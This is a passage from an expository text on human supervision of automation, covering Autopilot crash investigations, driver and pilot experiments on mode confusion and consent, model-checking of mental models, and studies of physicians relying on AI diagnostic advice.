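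Four crashes can't show how often drivers stop supervising, or whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. The outcome at Mountain View also depended on the road, as well as the driver and the car. An earlier crash had crushed the energy-absorbing cushion in front of the barrier, and California had not yet replaced it. The board thought the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

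### Attentive drivers who still crashed

If the driver at Mountain View had been looking at the road, he would probably have steered away, as he had before. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied 106 drivers on a Swedish test track to test whether keeping a driver's eyes on the road is enough to prevent such a crash.

The researchers and all the drivers worked for Volvo, but none of the drivers developed automated driving. Each rode in a Volvo that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car, mostly at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. The drivers could also glimpse the obstacle from a bend about 11 seconds earlier.

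| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Supervise a car designed to drive itself for the whole trip | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 3, first group | 30 | Half an hour of training, which covered obstacles the car would not detect | To look at the road | 7 hit it |
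| 3, second group | 30 | The same training | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit it |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers took their eyes off the road, or closed them, for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The reminders largely solved that problem. Shortly before the obstacle, drivers who had them were looking at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments (28%) still crashed, which suggests that inattention was not the whole explanation. Holding the wheel did not help either, as seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on it.

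The drivers' accounts suggest that they were waiting for the car to act. One had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Most of those who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. They had been told in training that the car did not detect objects on the road, but they had since watched it drive without a mistake for half an hour. In Lee and See's terms, they had information about both the system's process and its performance, and they apparently gave more weight to its performance.

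These experiments separate expectation from inattention better than an accident investigation can, because the researchers knew where the drivers were looking and what they had been told. The separation is clearest in the second experiment, where the five drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road for the whole of the last five seconds. It is less clear in the third, where 38% of those who crashed had looked away at some point in that period, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. The drivers who crashed may all have been looking by the time they needed to act, but inattention probably contributed to some of these crashes.

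The trust ratings fit the researchers' explanation but can't confirm it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they all gave their ratings afterwards, so drivers who had hit something had a reason to say they had relied on the car, and drivers who had steered around it had a reason to say they hadn't.

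The 28% is a poor guide to what would happen on a public road. The drivers were on a closed track with two test leaders in the car, and some said hitting the target probably wasn't dangerous. No group drove without automation, so we don't know how many people in an ordinary car would have hit the obstacle with three seconds' warning. But the experiment shows that a driver can be looking at the road, holding the wheel and properly instructed, and still leave the car to deal with an obstacle it will not avoid.

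### Whether the design creates the lapse

The drivers who looked away or fell asleep in the first experiment had been watching the car drive without error for up to half an hour. People usually get worse at detecting rare signals over a long watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have generally treated it as a limit of human attention. Peter Hancock, who led the trust meta-analyses, thinks they are wrong to attribute it to human attention.

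Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argued that the decline reflects a growing unwillingness to keep doing something unnatural more than a loss of ability. People rarely choose to stare at a display on which almost nothing happens. They do it because someone has built a system that requires it. Hancock compared the decline to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment. On this view, telling people to concentrate treats only a symptom, and the solution is to design systems that do not need a person to watch them.

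The vigilance decrement was a practical problem before anyone studied it in a laboratory. Norman Mackworth began the modern research in the 1940s because radar operators were missing the submarines they were searching for. This is one reply to Hancock's argument, but the two are compatible, because someone had designed the radar operator's job too.

Researchers who think monitoring draws on limited mental resources pose a more serious challenge. They point out that performance often, though not always, recovers after a rest. If they are right, people who have watched for a long time really are less able to detect a signal, even if a designer is to blame for making them watch.

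Researchers can try to settle this by looking at false alarms as well as misses. Suppose an observer at first detects 80% of signals and reports a signal 10% of the time when there is none. Later the observer detects only 60%. If false alarms have also fallen, to about 3%, the standard model of signal detection implies that the observer can still tell signals from noise just as well but has become more reluctant to respond. If false alarms are still at 10%, the observer has become worse at telling signals from noise. In fast-paced tasks that burden memory, researchers usually attributed the decrement to this loss of sensitivity. But *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* notes recent work suggesting that growing reluctance to respond can look like lost sensitivity, which has reopened the question.

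For car design, whether drivers can't keep watching or won't matters less than the fact that many of them stop, which a manufacturer can foresee. Hancock (2017), in *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, concluded that vigilance was "growing in importance" as automation spread, so he did not think that blaming design solved the problem.

Hancock's remedy is harder to apply. Removing the need for a watcher means either building a car that needs no supervision or leaving the driver to drive, with automation intervening only when something goes wrong. Giving a supervising driver other tasks would not be enough, since such tasks made people in the complacency experiments worse at catching failures. Hancock's argument also concerns people who have stopped watching, so it is little help with the Volvo drivers who saw the bag and waited.

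### What monitoring and warnings achieve

Warnings change where drivers look. In the Volvo experiments, none of the 16 drivers with the first version of the reminder looked away for more than eight seconds, but more than a third of those without it did. The NTSB cites a NHTSA study in which drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven. Combining a visual warning with a sound or vibration also worked better than using one kind alone.

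Warnings based on the steering wheel are generally too slow to prevent a crash that is already developing. Tesla shortened its delays after Mountain View, but by early 2020 a car travelling at 90 mph could still cover a quarter of a mile before its first alert. European rules then required a visual warning within 15 seconds and a sound after 30, whereas the whole sequence at Mountain View took less than six seconds. Such warnings can only help indirectly, by getting drivers into the habit of watching before anything goes wrong.

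They may instead get drivers into the habit of satisfying the sensor. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, researchers interviewed people who used Autopilot and Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving Beta. One described forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and shut the automation off. This driver seems to have considered the nudge a chore, separate from watching the road.

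Nudging the wheel too hard also switches Autopilot off, and another driver found this difficult to avoid. The safety check can therefore lead to mode confusion, because a driver who accidentally ends automatic steering without noticing may think the car is still steering. Wilson and colleagues have observed drivers of other Level 2 cars believing that the automation was on when it was off.

A camera aimed at the driver's face measures attention more directly and makes it harder to pass the check without looking up. But it can't detect whether the driver understands what he sees or intends to act. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard became urgent.

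### The Autopilot recall and later investigations

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. NHTSA had concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but released a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

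NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part, and it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This resembles the finding from the Volvo experiments, although crash records rarely show whether a driver was looking at the hazard. On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

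Better monitoring has not ended such crashes. In early 2024, two Fords ran into stopped vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia while using a system that allows hands-free driving and checks the driver's gaze with a camera. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists limitations of driver monitoring among the issues at Philadelphia, along with deficiencies in how Ford implemented its system and a lack of guidelines for all manufacturers. The board also examined alcohol-impaired driving in that case, since a drunk driver can be looking at the road and still be unable to respond.

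NHTSA upgraded its own investigation of the Ford system in January 2025. In October 2025, it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving, which still requires supervision, had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. A driver supervising Full Self-Driving has to catch many more kinds of error than a driver supervising lane-keeping on a motorway.

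European countries apply a United Nations regulation, in effect since September 2024, that requires Level 2 systems to check where drivers are looking as well as whether they are holding the wheel. The United States still has no performance standards for partial automation or driver monitoring, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, although in 2020 the board asked NHTSA to develop monitoring standards. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a commentary by human-factors researchers on the Mountain View report, also calls for regulators to set minimum requirements for how these systems interact with drivers.

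The reminders from the Volvo experiments could pass a standard that measured only gaze, even though more than a quarter of the drivers who received them hit the obstacle. Regulators could also require manufacturers to run a similar test, in which ordinary owners use the system long enough to get comfortable and then meet something it can't handle. A group driving the same route manually would show how many of the crashes to attribute to the automation.

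## Design measures that have been tested

To learn which design helps, researchers have to give similar people different designs and the same surprise. A regulator's test of one car against an unexpected obstacle shows only whether drivers can cope with that car. Sarter and her colleagues ran several comparative experiments with pilots, beginning in the late 1990s. They tried new signals for mode changes, studied pilots who had to approve what the automation proposed, and tested a display of a system's confidence in its advice. Other researchers have used computers to search designs for possible surprises, which requires no pilots.

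### Signals for a mode change

Experiments with text editors gave early evidence that better feedback can prevent mode errors. In 1986, Andrew Monk reported that playing a sound with each keystroke that varied with the current mode cut these errors by a third. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* compared people who changed mode with a key and people who used a foot pedal, with and without a visual sign of the mode. Both the pedal and the visual sign reduced errors, but the pedal worked better because people could feel which mode they had selected without looking.

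A pedal helps when the user changes the mode, but an autopilot that changes mode by itself has to signal this to the pilot, which in most cockpits means showing a new label on a display. Woods and Sarter doubted that minor changes to these labels would help much. In the VNAV ALT surprise on the 747-400, a display that met their three criteria would draw attention to the mode change, show the aircraft staying level beyond the top of descent, and let the pilot see at a glance that this path differed from the planned one.

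The experiments that followed dealt mainly with the first criterion, drawing attention to the change. Sarter explains why in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*. Pilots can read a label only by looking straight at it, so labels compete with everything else they have to look at. They can notice a vibration on the skin or a flash at the edge of vision while looking at something else.

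Aaron Sklar and Sarter tested vibration in 1999. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the participants were 21 flight instructors who averaged just over 600 flying hours. A third had the usual visual labels, a third wore a small vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both. They flew a desktop simulator of a glass cockpit while the experimenters triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

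Pilots with only visual labels noticed 83% of the changes, while both vibration groups noticed nearly all of them. The vibration groups also responded faster, usually by about a second, though in one case they took about two seconds instead of five. The advantage was greatest when pilots were busy reprogramming the automation, which is when a visual label is easiest to miss.

Mark Nikolic and Sarter then tested displays meant to be noticed in peripheral vision, comparing the standard labels with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more mode changes with either new display but still missed a considerable number. Neither these cues nor the vibrations made pilots worse at following the flight path or spotting other traffic.

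The cues also gave pilots a little information about what had changed. The visual cues used different colours for two kinds of mode change, and the wrist device vibrated on the inner or outer side. Pilots misidentified one of the 576 changes signalled by the peripheral displays and seven of the 168 signalled by vibration. Both totals include any changes they missed, so pilots did not necessarily identify all the others correctly.

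Each cue has practical weaknesses. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm to work the controls, and an aircraft's own vibration could mask it. Later research on the control of simulated drones found that people can also miss a change in a vibration when another brief signal arrives at the same moment. In a follow-up to the peripheral-vision study, detection fell significantly when the cue appeared against a moving background of similar colours. Sarter notes that modern flight decks typically have such backgrounds, so a strip that works on a desktop simulator may work less well in an aircraft.

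The detection rates are probably also too optimistic because the pilots' task included detecting uncommanded mode changes, so they knew to expect them. An airline pilot on a routine flight may not expect any. Vibration could have a larger advantage in those conditions, since a pilot can feel it without deciding to look, but the experiment did not test this.

Pilots also need to act on a mode change once they notice it. A wrist vibration would probably have done little to help the nine 747-400 pilots who looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it.

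### When a signal becomes a nuisance

On flights like those in Björklund's study, a wristband that vibrated for every mode change would go off about 35 times, mostly for changes the pilot already knew about. Limiting the signal to changes the pilot didn't command would help, but many of those are routine too, such as levelling off at a selected altitude.

Woods and Sarter list several ways feedback can be too intrusive. Voice alerts can sound too often or in the wrong situations, and alarms can be false. A loud warning can also start during an emergency and make it harder to deal with, so that the pilot's first reaction is "silence that thing!" But a designer who makes every signal discreet will recreate the original problem of too little feedback. Woods and Sarter recommend building prototypes and using data on crew performance to adjust how noticeable a signal is, when it comes and how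 much information it gives.

They also warn against adding a new signal for each problem. Each signal may work well by itself, but together they may produce more alerts than a crew can absorb. The experiments on vibration and peripheral vision each added one kind of cue to a simple simulator, so they can't show what would happen in an aircraft with ten.

Alerts can be made less disruptive by indicating how likely the problem is. Sarter describes "likelihood alarms", which signal whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, these are better than on/off alarms at helping operators decide whether to stop what they are doing.

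The earlier example of a detector that gives about ten false alarms for every real one shows why labelling alarms by certainty might help. Suppose nine of the ten false alarms are labelled "possible", while the real one and the remaining false one are labelled "certain". Half of the "certain" alarms are then real, compared with one in 11 of all alarms, so an operator has good reason to respond to them at once. The risk is that a real fault will sometimes be labelled "possible" and the operator will put off dealing with it.

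The timing of an interruption involves a similar compromise. In an experiment by Daniel McFarlane that Sarter cites, people who had to handle interruptions immediately did so promptly but made more errors in the task they had left. People who could negotiate when to respond were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked leaving the interruption too long. A designer therefore has to know how quickly each mode change needs attention. A change that removes speed protection just before landing needs attention immediately, but one that won't matter for 20 minutes can wait for a quiet moment.

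### Asking the pilot to approve

Automation can be designed to propose an action and carry it out only after the operator agrees, instead of announcing the action afterward. Researchers call this management by consent. It seems to deal with uncommanded changes directly, because nothing happens without the pilot's knowledge.

Interest in consent grew with plans for data link, which sends air traffic controllers' instructions to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice. The aircraft's computers can load these instructions directly, so the pilot only has to review and accept them. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots could do this. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict to find, while responding to a series of instructions from controllers.

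Some conflicts were between goals, where the instruction contained incompatible requirements. Others were in implementation, where the instruction was sensible but the automation carried it out incorrectly. A runway change that also deletes the altitude restrictions is an implementation conflict if the controller still expects the aircraft to meet them. A pilot can't detect this conflict by comparing the runway on the screen with the runway in the instruction, because the two match.

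The pilots often missed the conflicts and so approved actions they should have stopped. They did worse under time pressure and were particularly poor at catching implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected, as in the runway example.

Olson and Sarter attributed the misses to poor feedback and to pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do. Pilots who can't predict this can approve a proposal but can't check it, because checking requires their own idea of what the proposal should contain. Those who expect only the runway to change may not think of the restrictions. An approval screen that lists only the new runway would encourage this mistake, but a complete list of consequences could be too long to read before the aircraft has to turn.

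Olson and Sarter (1999) compared text and graphic displays, and also examined whether it matters how an instruction gets into the computer. Automatic loading reduced pilots' work, but according to Olson, pilots using it knew less about the current state of their aircraft. They were less likely to notice when an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, some responded late or started troubleshooting an autopilot they assumed was faulty. A plausible reason is that entering an altitude by hand gives the pilot a moment to compare it with the current one.

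Olson's doctoral research on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that nearly 25% of pilots missed an error on a page they had opened. This figure leaves out pilots who never opened the page, so it understates how many missed the error.

A pilot's approval may therefore be weak evidence that a proposal is safe. If two in every 100 proposals contain a conflict, and pilots catch half of these and never reject a good proposal, they will approve 99 proposals, of which 98 are sound. Their review raises the share of sound proposals from 98% to 99%. Catching nine in ten conflicts would raise it to 99.8%. In both cases, the record would contain a qualified person's approval of every action, and an investigator could easily take this as evidence that someone had checked each one.

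Many airlines require one pilot to confirm what the other has entered, but Olson cites research finding that the second pilot catches relatively few errors. Both pilots tend to understand the situation and the automation in the same way, so they expect and overlook the same things.

Refusing a proposal can be difficult too. In a survey of glass-cockpit pilots that Olson describes, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and the rest concerned taking manual control. A pilot who rejects a proposed descent has to work out another while the aircraft continues towards the runway, so approval is easier when time is short. Woods and Sarter criticised systems that make people choose between leaving the whole job to the machine and doing it all by hand. They thought people should be able to redirect the automation partway through. When automation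 asks for consent, this would mean letting the pilot keep the new runway and restore the old restrictions with one or two actions.

Another remedy is to have the computer look for conflicts between the pilot's goals and the automation's actions. An experimental system called the agenda manager did this by inferring goals from what pilots said and did. In 2001, Olson called it only partially successful. Like the pilot, the system can't detect a conflicting action without first identifying what the pilot wants.

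In their 2001 experiment, Olson and Sarter varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display, but pilots always had to give consent. The results therefore do not show that asking for consent is worse than letting the automation act without it. Conflicts were also far more common than on real flights, and pilots who found one in an early descent had a reason to look harder in the next. Pilots on a normal flight might approve hundreds of good proposals before meeting a bad one, so they could well miss more conflicts.

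### Showing how confident the system is

A pilot who can't check every recommendation carefully could focus on those most likely to be wrong. Knowing that a system is right 80% of the time does not help identify them, because the same figure applies to every recommendation. A system that estimates its confidence in each recommendation could help.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with an aid for flying in icing conditions. Ice changes how an aircraft handles and can make it stall at a speed that would normally be safe. The pilot also has to work out where the ice is, because a tail stall can require nearly the opposite response to a wing stall. Ordinary icing sensors mainly detect ice rather than its effect on the aircraft, so a system that could diagnose the effect would be valuable.

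The aid in the experiment used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also had a continually updated display of its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work. The reversals help explain how the display could have prevented stalls. A pilot who follows a recommendation and then sees the system's confidence falling has a reason to reconsider before the aircraft stalls, whereas a pilot who knows only the overall figure may assume that the response needs more time.

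This is stronger evidence about calibration than the trust ratings in most of the robot studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled, because McGuirl and Sarter could compare the pilots' estimates with the aid's actual accuracy and also measured what happened to the aircraft. But each group had only 15 pilots. The 28 approaches per pilot make each pilot's results more reliable without making the groups more representative, so one or two unusually good or bad pilots could still influence the comparison.

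The benefit also depends on the system showing less confidence when it is wrong. Suppose an aid gives bad advice in 20 of 100 icing encounters. If it shows low confidence in 16 of those 20, the pilot gets a warning in most of them. If it shows low confidence in only four, the display encourages the pilot to follow bad advice 16 times. A neural network can show high confidence in wrong advice when conditions are unlike those it learned from, and a pilot would especially want help in unfamiliar icing. A manufacturer would need to test the confidence figures as carefully as the advice.

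How a system words its advice can matter as much as the confidence it displays. In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared a status display, which describes the problem, with a command display, which recommends an action. Pilots handled icing better with either display than with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

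A pilot who gets a wrong diagnosis from a status display still has to choose a response and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit, a step that a pilot following a command can skip. The experiment suggests that a status display is safer when an aid is imperfect, but this advantage depends on the pilot having time to work out a response. If a collision is seconds away, the delay may be more dangerous than an occasional wrong command.

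A continuous confidence display adds another thing to monitor. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada later tried a less demanding approach, showing a cue only when a person's trust seemed to need correcting. In their 2020 experiment, every type of cue they tested improved calibration compared with no cue. However, the system has to infer from a person's behaviour alone whether they trust it too much or too little.

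### Searching a design for surprises

Simulator experiments can test only the situations that someone thinks to include. Designers worry most about surprises nobody has thought of, and a computer can look for some of these by working through the machine's logic.

The method starts by describing the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give an example from driving. Degani was driving at about 40 mph on a rainy night and set the cruise control. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles, by then forgetting that the cruise control was engaged. At his exit, he took his foot off the accelerator to slow down before a bend. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection.

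Andre and Degani describe the cruise control as having five states: off; on with no speed set; disengaged with a speed stored, as happens after the driver brakes; engaged but overridden by the driver with the accelerator; and actively controlling the speed. Every change between these states requires an action by the driver, except that when the driver is overriding the cruise control and the car slows to the set speed, the cruise control becomes active by itself.

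Suppose a driver has a simpler mental model with only two states. In this model, pressing the "set" button turns the cruise control on, and pressing either pedal turns it off. The table shows how the real machine and the driver's model respond to the same events.

| Event | Cruise control | What the driver believes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses "set" at 40 mph | Active, holding 40 mph | Cruise control is on |
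| Driver accelerates to 60 mph | Engaged but overridden | Cruise control is off |
| Driver releases the accelerator and the car slows to 40 mph | Active, holding 40 mph | Cruise control is off |

The driver is already wrong on the second line, but the car behaves as expected until the third. A person who always brakes before an exit, for example, could drive for years without meeting that combination of events.

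A program called a model checker finds such mismatches by examining every combination that the machine and the mental model can reach together. It needs to examine each combination only once, which is much less work than trying every sequence of actions. With six possible actions at each step, there are about 60 million sequences of ten steps, but five machine states and two beliefs can form only ten combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly in larger systems. Twenty on-off switches have about a million, which is manageable for a computer but not for a person with a checklist.

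Andre and Degani asked whether a driver who understood a car's cruise control perfectly could predict its behavior from the controls alone, without remembering earlier actions. Even this driver could not, because the switches look the same when the cruise control is on with no speed set as when it is engaged and overridden. After the driver releases the accelerator, the car will keep slowing in the first case and hold 40 mph in the second. Better training can't solve this problem, but a light that stays on while the cruise control is engaged would at least let the driver tell the two states apart.

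John Rushby, a computer scientist, applied model checking to an aircraft in 2002. His example was a surprise on the MD-88 airliner that pilots call "kill the capture":

1. The pilot selects an altitude, such as 5,000 feet, and a rate of climb. The autopilot climbs in vertical speed mode with altitude capture armed, so it is ready to level off.
2. As the aircraft approaches 5,000 feet, the autopilot switches to capture mode and starts to level off. Capture is now active and no longer armed.
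3. The pilot adjusts the rate of climb. This returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode but does not arm capture again.
4. The aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet and keeps going.

A pilot could reasonably believe that once capture is armed, the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude even if the rate of climb changes. That belief is correct until the aircraft enters capture mode. Rushby described both the autopilot and this simpler belief as state machines, then used a model checker to find the sequence of events in which they diverged. The capture phase also mattered at Bangalore, where selecting a lower altitude had an effect it would not have had moments earlier.

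Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that treats the display as a separate part of the problem. A user needs to distinguish between a machine's internal states only when the difference affects the task. Their method checks whether the display and the user's model together are enough to track those differences. It can reveal that the machine is in a different mode from the one the user would infer, that an action can have an effect missing from the user's model, or that an effect the user expects will not happen. Rushby's approach is convenient when a designer suspects a particular false belief, while Degani and Heymann's is more useful for deciding what a display or manual can safely leave out.

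All these results depend on the mental model that the analyst supplies. Researchers can derive one from training manuals, interviews or observation, but pilots do not all share it, and many of those whom Mauro and colleagues questioned could not fully explain the surprises they were asked about. A search using the manual's account of the autopilot could find no disagreement, yet most pilots could still be surprised because they believe something simpler. Running the search with several common misunderstandings would help, but it would also give engineers more possible problems to assess.

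The search also shows only that a disagreement is possible, not how often it will occur or whether it will do any harm. Someone still has to decide whether a mismatch that requires eight unusual actions deserves a redesign. Another line of research may help with this choice. Researchers asked airline pilots which mode changes they found difficult and then counted the independent paths through the logic of each one. The difficult changes had high counts, so designers could start with the parts of the system with the most complex logic, even without a mental model to compare.

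The method cannot detect some errors. A model checker would treat the 3.3 and the 33 in the Strasbourg aircraft's autopilot window as different displays, so the design could pass a check that the pilots had all the information they needed. The check would not cover how easily a tired or busy person can confuse the two displays, or how a captain who knew the mode could enter the wrong number from memory.

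The cruise-control analysis also explains the surprise better than it tests the method. Degani had already experienced the surprise when he and Andre analysed it, and the MD-88 problem was known before Rushby modelled it. These examples show that the method can find a real problem when an analyst describes the right part of the system. A more demanding test would apply the method to a new design, record the surprises it predicts, and then check whether those surprises, and no other serious ones, occur in simulators and in service.

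### What training can add

When a search finds a mismatch between the automation and a pilot's mental model, an engineer can change the automation or an instructor can try to change the mental model. Training is usually quicker to introduce, particularly on aircraft already in service, but the experiments so far give reasons to be cautious about relying on it alone.

Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by the automated data-link system. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. If he is right, a refresher course during this period would be more useful than one given soon after initial training. But pilots who differ in experience can also differ in other ways, so the pattern needs confirmation before an airline plans its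 courses around it.

Olson proposed teaching pilots about the limits of the automation with realistic scenarios on desktop computers. Airlines have little time in full simulators, but pilots could practise on a desktop trainer at home. They could "kill the capture", see the aircraft fly through its target altitude, and try again with different inputs. This addresses the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods saw in 737-300 trainees, who could state a rule but not apply it. The proposal's effect on surprises in flight has not yet been measured.

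In the Volvo test-track experiments, 31% of the drivers who had only the two-page manual hit the obstacle, compared with 27% of those who had half an hour of training. Chance could easily account for so small a difference, and the experiment was not designed to compare courses, but a large benefit from the longer training would probably have been visible. Training that makes people experience a failure, as Olson suggested for pilots, might counteract the effect of watching the car drive faultlessly for half an hour better than an explanation does.

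Woods and Sarter found that when teaching methods improved, economic pressure led organisations to train people to the same standard in less time rather than to a higher standard. One training manager told them that the manufacturers were "building a system that takes more time than we have for training people". A manufacturer that relies on training to cover a known mismatch therefore needs to check what airlines teach and whether pilots can still use it a year later.

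## People supervising AI recommendations and agents

Like the pilots with the icing aid, a doctor who consults an AI system gets advice that is usually right and has to work out when it isn't. Several recent experiments measure how well people do this. Less is known about how well people supervise AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, and most of the evidence on this comes from software development.

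### Forty-six physicians and an AI assistant

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant called CORA that answers questions about skin disease. It searches guidelines and textbooks and gives the most relevant passages to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Each of 46 physicians then worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in the same way:

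1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer with its sources and judged whether each source supported it.
3. The physician kept the original answer or changed it.

Out of 736 answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong ones and changed 23 right ones to wrong, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how well they judged CORA's advice, we need the cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

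| Who was right at first | Cases | Physician ended with the right answer | Physician ended with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 171 | 110 | 61 (rejected good advice) |
| The physician | 48 | 31 | 17 (gave way to bad advice) |

The physicians rejected good advice and gave way to bad advice at almost the same rate, about 35%. But they lost 61 answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by giving way to bad advice, because CORA was right much more often than they were. (CORA had agreed with the other six right answers they gave up, so those may have been slips.) On these counts CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it. If they had always picked the right answer when either they or CORA had it, they would have reached 94%.

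That doesn't mean doctors should copy CORA. These were written questions, but a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient. One of the 17 errors could also do far more harm than several of the 61.

The sources affected both kinds of mistake. Physicians accepted good advice from CORA in 93 of 121 cases when they thought at least one source supported it, and in 17 of 50 when they thought none did. But they also gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the wrong answer, and in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues think that a source on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well founded.

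The physicians who saw no support resisted bad advice very well, but they were not well calibrated either. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, and the physicians rejected its correct answer in 33 of those 50.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which sources looked convincing. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them more generously. No physician saw CORA's answers without sources. None reconsidered a question without CORA either, so some of the overall improvement could come from taking a second look.

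### When researchers plant the errors

CORA made too few mistakes to show much about the effects of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that deliberately introduced errors into some of ChatGPT's recommendations. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult the recommendations. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases.

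The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some in the second group may never have seen the errors.

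No group worked without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than none. Even when a doctor's wrong answer matches the AI's advice, automation bias may not be the cause, because the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes a comparison group in which the AI made suggestions that physicians couldn't see. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Those in the comparison group matched a wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

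A run of good advice may make bad advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the ratings were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The Volvo drivers had similarly watched the car drive perfectly for half an hour before it failed to avoid the obstacle.

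Other experts have been much less willing to change their minds. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made 560 assessments with AI support and reversed their initial judgement to agree with the AI only 67 times, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, about twice the share in which a correct suggestion prevented an error.

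How much people say they trust the advice does not show which mistake they will make. In a small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

### Whether people and AI do better together

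In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect either way in studies from 2022 and 2023, a hint that the shortfall might be fading.

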